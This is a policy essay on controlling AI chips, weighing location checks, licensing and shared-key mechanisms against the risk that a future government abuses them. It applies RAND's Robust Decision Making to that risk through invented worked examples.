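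The paper's examples show that one mechanism can have many uses. A chip that can prove its location might let a company sell to more countries, because regulators would know if it moved and could deactivate it there. A chipmaker could also monitor use to enforce its own terms of sale, for instance by catching customers who build AI clusters from cheaper gaming chips, which would help protect its prices but do nothing for safety.

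Ansari's review covers 20 mechanisms and focuses more on whether they work. Cloud providers' billing records are available now, and customer checks could follow soon, but meters that securely count a chip's operations still need years of research. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that secure chip-level mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The current American president's term ends in January 2029, so a system ordered now would come into wide use under a successor.

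Ansari also argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has tried to tamper with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on a similar standard. Detecting tampering works well against owners who cheat, but it does not help against a controller who abuses the system with valid keys, because a properly signed order leaves no sign of tampering.

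### Ball's objection to on-chip monitoring

Ball, who proposed the licensed private regulators, objects that on-chip monitoring amounts to a mandated backdoor. Manufacturers would be legally required to build in a way for someone other than the owner to observe or control the chip, and they could not guarantee that only the intended people would use it.

Intruders can take control of a tool built for lawful use, as they did in a Greek telephone network. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to the mobile phones of the Greek prime minister and about a hundred other people by activating wiretapping functions in the network's equipment. The manufacturer had built in these functions for lawful use by police. No Greek official had to misuse them, because the intruders controlled them directly.

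The objection is much stronger against some tools than others. Sales records and customer checks add nothing to the chip. A location check adds a signing key and some software. Someone who stole the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else but could not stop it from working. A licensing system is much more dangerous, because whoever obtains the issuer's key can counterfeit licenses, and whoever disables the issuer can prevent every chip from renewing its license. If hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI, such an attack could do more harm than many of the misuses the licenses were meant to prevent.

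AI chips already run software that their maker updates and signs, so their owners already trust an outsider, as supporters of chip-level controls can point out. But a maker that abuses that trust now loses customers. A legal mandate would keep customers from switching to a chip without the control mechanism, at least wherever the country could enforce the mandate.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

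The United States had no general registry of domestic AI chips in early December 2026. It was mainly trying to stop chips abroad from being smuggled to China. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued remote-access rules meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they may not buy. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An American supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers who had already passed background checks now faced an entirely new layer of compliance.

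The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to adopting, would make Commerce set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or by monitoring inventories. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed on December 3 to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. The defense bill had not yet passed.

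How much a later government could reuse depends on which methods Commerce chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three in the bill as drafted: inspecting facilities, accepting companies' statements, or having chips send signals that reveal their location. Inspections and statements leave nothing behind in the chip. Signals are harder for smugglers to fake, but they create a permanent channel between the chip and whoever collects the signals.

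Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, once opposed tighter controls. In August 2025 it publicly rejected backdoors and kill switches, calling them a gift to hackers. In March 2026 an industry group it belongs to called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", although Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. On November 30, the day before congressional hearings began, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out its chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 chips.

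Fleet Intelligence relies partly on the timing method described above, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. Catching smugglers mostly requires knowing the country, so the government would lose little by forgoing greater precision.

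Nvidia is also becoming a controller. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now makes neoclouds hand over lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. It can also take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. Nvidia has not published these requirements. If a government declines to build a registry, a company may therefore build a large part of one anyway. No statute would limit how the company used it, and the company would have a commercial interest in which customers succeed.

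China suspects that American chips already contain such controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had a backdoor, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that it did. A year later, Beijing denounced the three export-control measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an interest in making these accusations because it wants the chips without conditions. But it also has reason to be wary of a law that would require foreign-controlled tracking, even without evidence of a backdoor.

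This suspicion could make the tools less useful. Sastry and colleagues warned that restrictions would encourage China to build a supply chain without American parts, which would leave American officials with fewer chips to monitor. The suspicion would also complicate any agreement to slow AI development, because China would hardly accept verification by hardware that only Washington could control. Each government would need technical limits that bind the other.

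### Proofs that answer only yes or no

The most private way to check a rule is to reveal only whether a company kept it. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size. Trusted hardware at the data center would measure each run, compare the total with the limit and send the inspector a signed yes or no. The inspector would check the signature and learn nothing about the model, the data or the method. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the "information barriers" that nuclear experts have developed to confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design. They think such technology, if it proves feasible and secure, could greatly reduce the potential for surveillance.

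The privacy protection then depends on who chooses the questions. If an official knows that a training run used between 1 and 1,024 units of computing power, ten yes-or-no questions can find the exact number, because each can halve the remaining range. Twenty can single out one customer among a million. A one-bit answer protects privacy only if the controller cannot keep asking, so the treaty or statute has to fix the questions and how often officials may ask them.

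A proof also covers only the hardware that takes part. A company could truthfully answer yes at one data center while keeping a second one undeclared. Inspectors would still need sales records or some other way to count the chips, so a private proof cannot entirely replace a registry.

### Three keys out of five

Another approach is to divide control of the mechanism. Heim and colleagues describe a "start switch" that several parties would share through cryptography, so that they could vote on or veto the riskiest uses of computing power. Nuclear weapons have locks based on a similar idea. In proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would check everything that passes between an AI chip and the outside world. Several parties would have to sign any change to the rules it enforces.

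Suppose that five organizations each hold a key, and that a chip accepts a new rule only if three of them sign it. Each holder has a 10% chance of being willing to sign an abusive rule, independently of the others. With a single key holder, the chance of abuse would be 10%. With three of five, it is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The arrangement is also reliable. If each holder is 90% likely to approve a good rule, at least three will approve it 99% of the time.

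Now suppose that one government has a 10% chance of being dishonest, and that a dishonest government gets the signature of every holder it can pressure. If the government is honest, all five holders decide independently, as before.

| Holders the government can pressure | Chance that an abusive rule gets three signatures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 10.8% |

When three holders are under government pressure, the five-key system is slightly worse than a single key. A dishonest government always succeeds, which accounts for 10 points, and the holders may still misbehave on their own under an honest one. A dishonest government could also block any change, because the other two holders cannot supply the three signatures required.

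This could easily happen by accident. If the holders were Nvidia, the Commerce Department, an American cloud company, a European regulator and a Chinese one, the US government could pressure the first three, even though the group would look varied. Anthropic gave way when the government used an export rule against it, and a chipmaker that depends on export licenses would find a similar demand hard to refuse.

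If four signatures were required, a dishonest government with three holders would need one more, and the overall chance of abuse would fall to 1.9%. But a good rule would then pass only 92% of the time, and any two holders could block it. Two Chinese or two American holders, for example, could refuse a security repair to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. It is usually better to keep the threshold at three and choose holders so that no government can pressure more than two, counting each company under any government whose licenses and contracts it depends on, as well as the one where it has its headquarters.

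### Functions that nobody can change alone

Manufacturers could also limit what a chip's hardware can do. If a chip has a circuit that reports its location but none that can stop its work, a software update cannot turn it into a remote off switch. The chip's functions last only as long as the chip itself, which resembles a sunset clause. A government that wanted the power to shut chips off would have to get manufacturers to design a new chip and then wait for owners to replace the old ones, which would take years and be difficult to hide.

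However, fixed functions make mistakes permanent. In the licensing design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can modify, so that owners cannot substitute their own. A thief who steals the matching private key can therefore license those chips for as long as they last. If the maker could replace the stored key remotely, it could also hand control to someone else. Requiring several parties to approve each replacement is a reasonable compromise, provided that no government can pressure enough of them to get one approved.

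The limit also has to cover the software that runs beneath the enforcement software. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations and power use, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement because engineers designed them to find faults and they are accessible through the chip's built-in software. Anyone who can rewrite that software could falsify the readings. Independent experts would therefore need to inspect the design and check that the factory followed it.

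A government can send police to a domestic data center or have the power company cut it off, no matter who holds the keys to a remote switch on the chips. At home, the switch mainly lets officials act faster, more selectively and with fewer witnesses. It gives them a power they would otherwise lack over chips abroad, so foreign buyers have the most reason to demand that some of the keys be kept where the US government can't obtain them.

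## How a robustness screen can count the future controller

Spreading the keys across several countries makes abuse of a chip control less likely, but a planner still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed over several decades, is a widely used method for making choices under this much uncertainty. It can handle uncertainty about who will be in charge, but people who apply it to AI policy usually leave that uncertainty out.

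### Robust Decision Making

The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. As British ships sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. Everyone knew which forces each side had, but the modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. RAND later found a better use for models that nobody trusts to predict, which is to run them thousands of times on different assumptions and look for the conditions under which a plan fails.

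*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-step cycle. One of its examples is a Southern California water agency that had planned to use much more groundwater and recycled water, without considering climate change.

1. The people involved agree on the plan, its goals and what they are unsure about. The agency decided that its plan would fail if total costs came out at least 20% above the best estimate.
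2. Analysts run the plan through many plausible futures. RAND used 200, which differed in climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency carried out its plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them.
3. A statistical search shows what the failures have in common. Costs were high when three things happened together: at least 10% less precipitation, at least 3% less of it reaching the aquifers, and a bigger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.
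4. The analysts compare the plan with alternatives that might fix the weakness, and the cycle can start again. Keeping the same plan, but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and storage, which failed in 25.

A robustness screen doesn't require people to agree on how likely a drought is. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends the method for advanced AI for similar reasons. Policies that rely on a forecast tend to lead to gridlock when people disagree about it and overconfidence when they agree.

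### Where the controller drops out

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making separate levers, which the decision-maker can choose, from uncertainties, which nobody can choose or predict. In AI policy the decision-maker is usually the government, so analysts treat its future conduct as a lever, as though today's planners will still be making the choices in 2040. As a result, nobody tests the plan against a future government that has different goals.

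Sarma and colleagues list values and objectives among the things decision-makers bring to a forecast, so they mean the values of whoever is deciding now. They also want agencies to settle in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. A planner worried about who will later control this capacity could add political warning signs, such as a president dismissing inspectors general or a testing body that stops publishing.

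A political warning sign is harder to respond to than a drought. The water agency wanted its five-yearly checks to work, but a president who has replaced the testing body's staff with loyalists is also the person who would normally have to fix the problem. So either someone outside the executive must be able to respond, or the response must happen by default, as when a power lapses because the legislature has not renewed it.

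RAND has treated a future government as an uncertainty at least once. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress promised to help insurers pay for very large losses if they resumed coverage. Before Congress renewed the promise in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both agencies assumed that without the promise, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND's analysts didn't know what a future Congress would do, so they tested compensation levels from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses. Lempert and colleagues report that at almost any level above zero, the agencies would have found that the promise saved taxpayers money.

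This is a good precedent, because the result depended on an unstated assumption about future politicians. But unlike a generous Congress, someone who wants to abuse a chip registry will look for its weak points, so a random sample of 200 futures may miss the case that matters most. Military planners address this problem by having a separate team try to defeat the plan, and a governance tool needs the same test. The team might find that a registry, like the water plan, fails badly only when several conditions coincide: the president ignores the courts, the records show what each customer runs, and a single office can act on them. Preventing any one of these would then remove most of the danger.

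In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, raters assume a good-faith government, so abusive officials can appear in the crisis but not in the response. The team built its scenarios about concentration of power from three yes-or-no questions, which give eight combinations: whether somebody intended the outcome, whether that person had the authority to act, and whether a human approved the decisive step. Rating every capability under a dishonest government too would double the number of ratings in the full table (65 capabilities by 28 scenarios) from 1,820 to 3,640, and the team already finds expert time its main constraint. Repeating the ratings only for capabilities that did well the first time would take much less of it.

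### The Institute for Progress and its fifth criterion

The Institute for Progress goes further than most and has an explicit rule about misuse. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, make 23 recommendations for a future in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI. IFP wants each policy to meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
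2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not establish a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

Only the fifth criterion is about the controller, and IFP's one example of misuse is concentrating power in a few companies. Its historical warnings, from the Dutch East India Company to Purdue Pharma, are also about companies. In their summary for Noahpinion, the IFP researchers worry about the government implementing regulation "counterproductively", but they seem to fear incompetence more than abuse. IFP says that all 23 proposals meet its criteria, but it doesn't score each one against the fifth.

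Most of the proposals probably meet it. An abusive government would gain very little from a stockpile of respirators, cleaner indoor air or new power lines. IFP also generally prefers that companies disclose information to the public instead of only to officials, which leaves officials with fewer secrets to exploit. One proposal even restrains the executive by making it harder for an administration to disrupt energy projects that already have permits. Five others are harder to judge.

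| Proposal | What an honest government could do | What an abusive government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Place the federal testing body's staff inside AI companies and let it fund their safety work | Learn early what unreleased models can do | Learn companies' research plans and steer contracts to its friends |
| Have intelligence agencies help AI companies catch spies | Stop a foreign state from stealing a model | Watch employees who talk to journalists |
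| Combine data from internet, cloud and financial companies to trace AI-run cyberattacks | Find an attack that hits thousands of targets at once | Search the same data for the contacts of opponents |
| Keep a registry of AI chip sales | Catch smugglers and verify a treaty | Find the chips that its critics depend on |
| Build a highly secure government data center that could hold companies' model weights | Protect a dangerous model from thieves | Take the best model and keep it for its own use |

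Several of these proposals pass the fifth criterion because of how it is worded. Giving intelligence agencies more to do does not create a new regulatory apparatus, since the agencies already exist and do not regulate anybody. Yet this proposal has more potential for surveillance than most regulation. IFP wants the White House to direct it through a classified memorandum, which would make abuse hard for outsiders to notice. The cyberattack proposal is easy to overlook because IFP lists it under resilience, the category that people who distrust state power usually like best.

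The data center seems the most dangerous of the five. IFP would move companies' most sensitive weights there "if the situation demands it", but does not say who would decide that. Good security at the site would keep out thieves, but it could also give a few officials the exclusive access to powerful AI that Forethought worries about. IFP could reduce this danger without losing much, for example by proposing that the company keep one of the keys needed to run its model and that a court approve any transfer the company opposes.

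The registry has a similar gap. Chipmakers would check that their products do not reach "irresponsible or untrusted parties", a phrase that a later administration could apply to a company it disliked. IFP considers autonomy more important than size for the testing body, but also wants the body to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. These aims conflict if the White House is pressuring the body. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, observes that the proposals would give countries, especially the United States, more options. That makes the proposals valuable, but a government that chooses badly would gain the same options.

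### Three rules and a worked example

Once analysts have scored each option in each future, they need a rule for choosing. Three are common.

Under the best-worst-case rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the planner finds each option's worst possible result and picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares options within each future:

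regret = (the highest value any option has in that future) − (the value of this option in that future)

The planner finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

Under the "good enough in most futures" rule, the planner sets a standard, counts the futures in which each option meets it, and picks the option with the highest count. RAND analysts often use a version of this rule in which an option is good enough if its regret stays below some limit.

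Suppose a government can create a testing body, create a chip registry with a remote shut-off, or build nothing. The risk from AI may turn out to be high or low, and the controller may be trusted or abusive. The values below are invented and measure how much better or worse each outcome is than if the government had built nothing.

| Option | High risk, trusted | Low risk, trusted | High risk, abusive | Low risk, abusive | Largest regret |
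|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Testing body | +4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| Registry with shut-off | +10 | +2 | −12 | −12 | 12 |

A planner who considers only a trusted controller uses just the two "trusted" columns. The registry beats both alternatives in each column, so the planner needs no rule to choose between them. If the planner also considers the abusive controller, the answer changes and depends on the rule. In the last row of the next table, "good enough" means within one point of the best option.

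| Rule | Choice with a trusted controller only | Choice with both controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Registry (worst value +2) | Build nothing (worst value 0) |
| Minimax regret | Registry (largest regret 0) | Testing body (largest regret 6) |
| Good enough in most futures | Registry (2 futures of 2) | Testing body (3 futures of 4) |

The best-worst-case rule is a poor fit for this problem because almost any tool can do a little harm in the wrong hands, so the rule nearly always favours building nothing. Here it rejects a testing body that might do 4 units of good because that body might also do 1 unit of harm. Minimax regret avoids this by also counting the good that a government misses when it lacks a tool.

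But minimax regret depends on which options are on the list, so someone could change the result by adding one. Suppose an official who wants the registry adds a fourth option, a power to license every AI model. It is worth +30 if risk is high and the controller is trusted, +2 if risk is low, and −100 under an abusive controller. Nobody would choose it, but it raises the largest regret to 30 for building nothing, 26 for the testing body and 20 for the registry, so minimax regret now favors the registry. Planners should remove options that nobody would choose before calculating regret, and be suspicious of anyone who insists on keeping one.

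The weakness of "good enough in most futures" is that the result depends on which futures analysts list. If they write nine technical scenarios with a trusted government and one with an abusive government, the registry will look like the best choice in nine futures out of ten. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody assigns weights to scenarios, the mix of scenarios on the list determines how much each kind counts. In their example, 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American disaster-planning set were about terrorism, which skewed the government's list of necessary capabilities toward terrorism too. Giving each technical scenario both a good and a bad controller is a simple way to keep the abusive cases from being outnumbered, though it still treats the two controllers as equally important.

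### How likely abuse has to be

A planner who is willing to use probabilities can calculate how likely abuse would have to be to change the decision. Let *a* be the chance that the controller is abusive, and suppose that high and low risk are equally likely. Under a trusted controller the registry is then worth (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 on average, and the testing body is worth (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. Their expected values are

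registry: 6(1 − a) − 12a = 6 − 18a

testing body: 2.5(1 − a) − a = 2.5 − 3.5a

The registry beats the testing body only if *a*, the chance of abuse, is below about 24%, and it beats building nothing only if *a* is below about 33%. The testing body beats building nothing until *a* reaches about 71%. So someone who thinks the chance of abuse is 40% should reject the registry but want the testing body.

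Two objections from earlier in the debate change these figures. An abusive government could do some of the harm without the tool, and building nothing leaves private companies with unchecked power. Suppose half of the abuse would happen anyway, or suppose either tool would also curb private power, which is worth another 3 units under a trusted controller.

| Assumption | Registry beats building nothing if abuse is less likely than | Registry beats the testing body if abuse is less likely than |
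|---|---|---|
| Original values | 33% | 24% |
| Half the abuse would happen anyway | 50% | 39% |
| Either tool curbs private power | 43% | 24% |
| Both | 60% | 39% |

The argument about private power strengthens the case for building something, but it doesn't favor the registry over the testing body, because in this example both curb private power equally. The largest regret from building nothing rises from 10 to 13, which makes building nothing the worst of the three options under minimax regret. To justify choosing the registry, people who fear private power would have to show that it curbs that power better than a testing body does. That may be true, since a company can ignore a bad test result more easily than a shutdown.

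The extra 3 units apply only under a trusted controller because an abusive one would probably use its power over companies for its own ends. A fuller analysis would also vary the companies' leaders, giving eight futures from two levels of risk, two kinds of government and two kinds of company leadership. The value of building nothing would then no longer be the same in every future.

The chance of abuse also depends on how long the tool lasts. If each presidential term has an independent 10% chance of an abusive controller, the chance of at least one abusive controller over five terms is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The 41% figure is the relevant one if the damage from a single abusive term would last, and the 10% figure if it would end with that term.

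- If the harm ends with the abuser's term, 10% is the right figure, since the registry does good in the other terms. The registry is then the best option.
- If a single abuser would wipe out all the good the registry ever did, 41% is the right figure. The registry is then worse than building nothing, and the testing body is the best option.
- If the abuser never leaves office, but the good from earlier terms still counts, an abuser will on average be in charge for about 26% of the five terms. The testing body then narrowly beats the registry.

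Whether a 10% chance per term favours the registry or the testing body depends on how long the damage lasts. The 10% figure is far too optimistic for any tool that could help its controller stay in power.

### Adding a better option

In Robust Decision Making, planners are supposed to use a plan's weaknesses to improve it, as the water agency did. The registry is clearly open to abuse, so the planner should try to design one that is harder to abuse. Suppose legal limits and shared keys would prevent 80% of the harm and 10% of the good, as the moderate limits did in the earlier example about blocking models. The limited registry is then worth +9 if risk is high, +1.8 if risk is low and −2.4 under an abusive controller.

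The registry with limits has a largest regret of 2.4, compared with 6 for the testing body. Its expected value is higher than that of building nothing as long as the chance of abuse is below about 69%. The registry without limits is better only if that chance is below about 6%, so nearly anyone with any doubts about future governments should prefer the limits.

The limited registry beats the testing body under minimax regret only if its limits prevent more than half of the abuse. A president who can dismiss everyone who holds a key might get around most of those limits. Planners should therefore test the limits against a hostile controller as carefully as they test the tool, instead of assuming what share of the abuse the limits would prevent.

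### Four ways to count misuse

A planner can treat possible misuse as a reason to reject a capacity outright, vary it across the scenarios, count its expected harm, or count only the harm that the abuser couldn't do without the capacity.

| Way of counting | What the planner does | Result with the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rejects any tool that could do more than a set amount of harm, here 5 units | The registry is out, and the testing body stays in. |
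| Scenario dimension | Scores every tool under both controllers, without probabilities, and compares regrets | The testing body wins. |
| Expected cost | Multiplies the harm by the chance of an abusive controller | The registry wins if that chance is below 24%. |
| Net cost | Does the same, but leaves out harm that would happen anyway | The registry wins below 39% if half the harm would happen anyway. |

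Opponents of this exercise often say that a sufficiently pessimistic planner will reject everything. This is a good objection to a veto that tolerates no harm. Such a veto would rule out even a fire brigade, because a corrupt mayor could order it to let a critic's house burn. The veto therefore has to allow some harm, and someone has to justify how much.

A fair veto should also apply to building nothing. If high risk with no tool would mean a loss of 20 units for society, then every option in the example ends below −15 in at least one future. A veto at −15 would therefore reject all three and leave the planner with no advice. The other ways of counting don't have this problem. Regret includes missed benefits, and under expected cost a pessimist has to say how likely abuse is, not just that it is possible.

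Counting only the harm a tool adds has the opposite fault, because it can justify almost any tool. If an abuser could do 90% of the registry's harm without it, building the registry is better than building nothing until the chance of abuse reaches 83%. If the abuser could do all of that harm without it, the registry is better however likely abuse is. Supporters of a tool should therefore have to show how an abuser would do the same harm without it, and how long that would take.

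Estimates of abuse are also likely to be partisan. Few officials will write down a 30% chance that the other party's next president will be a tyrant, and their opponents would dismiss the figure if they did. This problem affects expected cost the most. Lempert and colleagues suggest avoiding it by asking "What assumptions would we need to believe" to prefer one option to another. With the original values, people who put the chance of abuse at 5% and 20% both prefer the registry, and people who put it at 40% and 60% both prefer the testing body. Two people need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates are on opposite sides of 24%.

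Partisan distrust may even cancel out over time. Suppose each party thinks its own presidents have a 10% chance of being abusive and the other party's have a 50% chance. If both expect to hold office half the time, both estimate an average risk of 30%. They agree that the testing body is better than the registry, even though they disagree about which party is more dangerous. This averaging applies only to tools that will outlast the current government. A party that expects to win every election, or plans to abolish the tool before it loses, has no reason to average.

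Planners can use vetoes and scenario dimensions without estimating the probability of abuse, but they still have to estimate how much harm an abuser could do. Debate over harm is usually less partisan than debate over probability, because it is largely about what the tool can do. An engineer can judge whether a registry could shut down one company's chips without having an opinion about any politician. The net-cost approach also requires planners to estimate how long an abuser would need to build a substitute, which is easier to investigate than anyone's character.

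A robustness screen also needs someone to write its scenarios. Mengesha proposes an official registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for various AI crises. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios, partly to keep any interest group from capturing the process. A similar panel could define the abusive controllers for a robustness screen. But the quality of a company's plan could also affect its access to government contracts and how leniently regulators treat it. An official who controlled those rewards could use them to favour friends, so the proposal would need to go through the same screen as any other tool.

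The hardest objection is that a tool can change who comes to power. Brennan and Buchanan argued that powerful offices attract people who want to exploit them. Suppose the chance of abuse is 20% without the registry. At that level the registry is worth 2.4 and the testing body 1.8. If the registry draws enough abusers to the presidency to raise the chance to 25%, its value falls to 1.5 and the testing body becomes the better choice. This calculation still overstates the registry's value, because the additional abusers would also misuse the army, the tax office and the rest of the government.

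Scenario planners can handle this by describing the political situation instead of the winner. They might add a future in which an abusive candidate wins only if there is a registry to control. If risk is high in that future, building nothing is worth 0, the testing body is worth +4 under its trusted controller, and the registry is worth −12. Adding this future raises the registry's largest regret from 12 to 16.

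Net cost is the least reliable estimate here because it depends on how much of the harm would have happened without the tool. If a ruthless president won office because of the tool, none of that president's harm would have happened without it. An analyst would then be wrong to discount half the harm on the grounds that the president would have found another way to do it.

A veto already assumes that an abuser will come to power, so whether the tool attracts one does not affect the calculation. However, a veto can miss the danger that refusing a tool brings an abuser to power, for instance if an AI disaster leads frightened voters to elect someone who promises to ignore the courts. A tool's effect on who gains power can also be favourable, if Andersen and Doucette's finding about impartial officials extends to a testing body.

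A planner can combine these methods. For a tool that could help its controller stay in office, a veto with a stated limit seems best, because nobody may be able to correct a mistake later. For most other tools, scoring both kinds of controller and publishing the break-even chance of abuse would let people with very different politics check the decision. The planner should apply discounts for harm that would happen anyway last, and only with evidence of how an abuser would manage without the tool.
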